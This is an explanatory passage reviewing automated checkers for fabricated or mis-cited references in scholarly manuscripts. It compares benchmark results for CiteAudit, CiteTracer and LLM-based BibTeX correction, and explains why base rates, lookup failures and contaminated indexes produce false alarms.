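*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test, with 6,475 real and 2,967 fake citations. They also count a citation as fake if it gives the wrong author, venue or year for a real paper. They made 2,500 of the fakes by altering real references and found the other 467 in actual manuscripts.

Their own checker also searches the web and scholarly databases, then uses a language model to compare the details. The table compares the checker with three general models and GPTZero, a commercial detector. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

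| Checker | Fakes found in manuscripts | Real references flagged, altered set | Real references flagged, manuscript set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 95.1% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.7% | 93.8% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.4% | 0% | 47.7% |

GPT-5.2's false alarms don't support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the altered set is a good substitute for real cases. The model wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the altered set but nearly half of the 2,889 in the manuscript set. A developer who chose it for its perfect record on the altered set would badly underestimate how often it flags real references in manuscripts. Shi and colleagues tested the similarity between the sets statistically, but only for how often GPTZero caught fakes.

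Mistakes in reading the reference list can also cause false alarms. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) test CiteTracer, a checker they built. It wrongly labelled 34 of 1,023 real references (3.3%) as hallucinated when it received them as structured data, and 69 of 1,015 (6.8%) when it had to extract them from PDF files. It caught 99.8% of the altered references in both cases.

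### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a low false alarm rate produces many mistakes when fakes are rare. Suppose one reference in 200 is fake, and a checker catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real references. Out of 20,000 references, it would catch 90 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 995 real references, so only about 8% of the references it flagged would be fake.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
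|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real | 995 | 18,905 | 19,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,085 flags, or about 8%, are correct. One invented citation in 200 is a realistic rate, since Zhao and colleagues estimated about one in 256 for arXiv in August 2025.

The published precision of CiteAudit's checker is much higher, at 75% of flags correct in the manuscript set, but fakes made up 14% of that set. If one in 200 citations were fake, only about 8.5% of the checker's flags would be correct.

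Such a checker can still save work, because someone would have to examine 1,085 references instead of 20,000. If a second checker had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would cut the list to 81 fakes and about 50 real references, so about 62% of the remaining flags would be right. But two checkers that search the same databases will often miss the same real work.

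Screening a whole literature requires a much lower false alarm rate. The *Lancet* audit, which used strict filtering, wrongly flagged about four in every million references it checked.

### Correcting references instead of flagging them

A lookup can also repair a reference before it reaches a manuscript. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and lead authors of 931 real papers. The models could search the web and had to return each reference in BibTeX, a format that stores the title, authors, year and other details in separate fields.

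The models filled in 83.6% of the fields correctly, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. They got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers but 65.0% for recent ones, although they searched for nearly all of the recent papers. Most errors were omissions or partial matches, and only 1.8% of fields were fabricated.

The researchers then looked each paper up with a program called clibib, which fetches publishers' records, and had the models revise their references to match. This raised the share of correct fields to 91.5% and of fully correct references to 78.3%, and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. Letting GPT-5 and Claude use clibib themselves while writing worked less well. It raised their accuracy from 80.9% to 85.3% and introduced errors into 4.8% of the correct fields.

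The gains may be somewhat inflated. Rao and Callison-Burch used clibib to build much of the answer key, although they also compared it with other databases. A model that copies clibib's record will therefore tend to match the key, even where both are wrong. In the more successful procedure, the program also seems to have received each paper's web address or identifier from the test's own data, whereas models using clibib themselves had to find it first. All the papers were real, and the study doesn't measure how often a checker would call a real reference fake.

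### Where lookups fail

Many real works are hard to find in databases. When GPT-5 and Claude used clibib, 11.1% of their lookups found nothing. The failure rate was 2.8% for quantum computing but 18.2% for AI, where many workshop papers and preprints have no identifier. Trying again helped, and 97.9% of the references had at least one successful lookup. A checker that treats one failed search as proof of fabrication will wrongly flag citations of obscure work as fabricated.

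Li and colleagues deal with this by adding a third verdict, "potential", for references that a person should check. These include blog posts and software pages, references that cite an author by a nickname, and those with details such as page numbers that no database records. CiteTracer correctly gave this verdict to all 271 such references in the test, though none were blog posts or software pages. When the researchers replaced its three specialised judging prompts with a single general one, the F1 for this group fell from 95.8 to 20.8, so software seems to need specific provision for undecided cases.

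Databases can also contain records of works that don't exist. Some indexes create records from the reference lists of published papers. If one of those papers cites an invented work, the index may create a record for it with the same title, authors and year. A checker that searches for the reference will then find a perfect match, because the record was copied from the fake citation. This has happened in Google Scholar.

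Searching a second index won't help if both indexes took the entry from the same reference list. Requiring several citations, as Zhao and colleagues did, can also fail once other authors copy the invented reference. A publisher's page or a copy of the paper itself is much stronger evidence than an entry in an index.

A checker's memory could cause a similar problem. CiteTracer stores each reference it accepts and consults this store first in later checks, so it could repeat a mistake. CiteAudit skips the outside search when a reference is at least about 92% similar to one it has already verified, so a fake that differs from a verified one by a word or two might pass.

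Finally, a real and correctly cited paper may not support the claim attached to it. If a user cites a study of sleep in mice as evidence about hospital porters, CiteCheck will label the reference exact because the title, authors and identifier all match. Khajavi and colleagues designed it to check whether a work exists and whether its details are right. They leave the claim to other tools, so someone still has to compare it with what the paper found.
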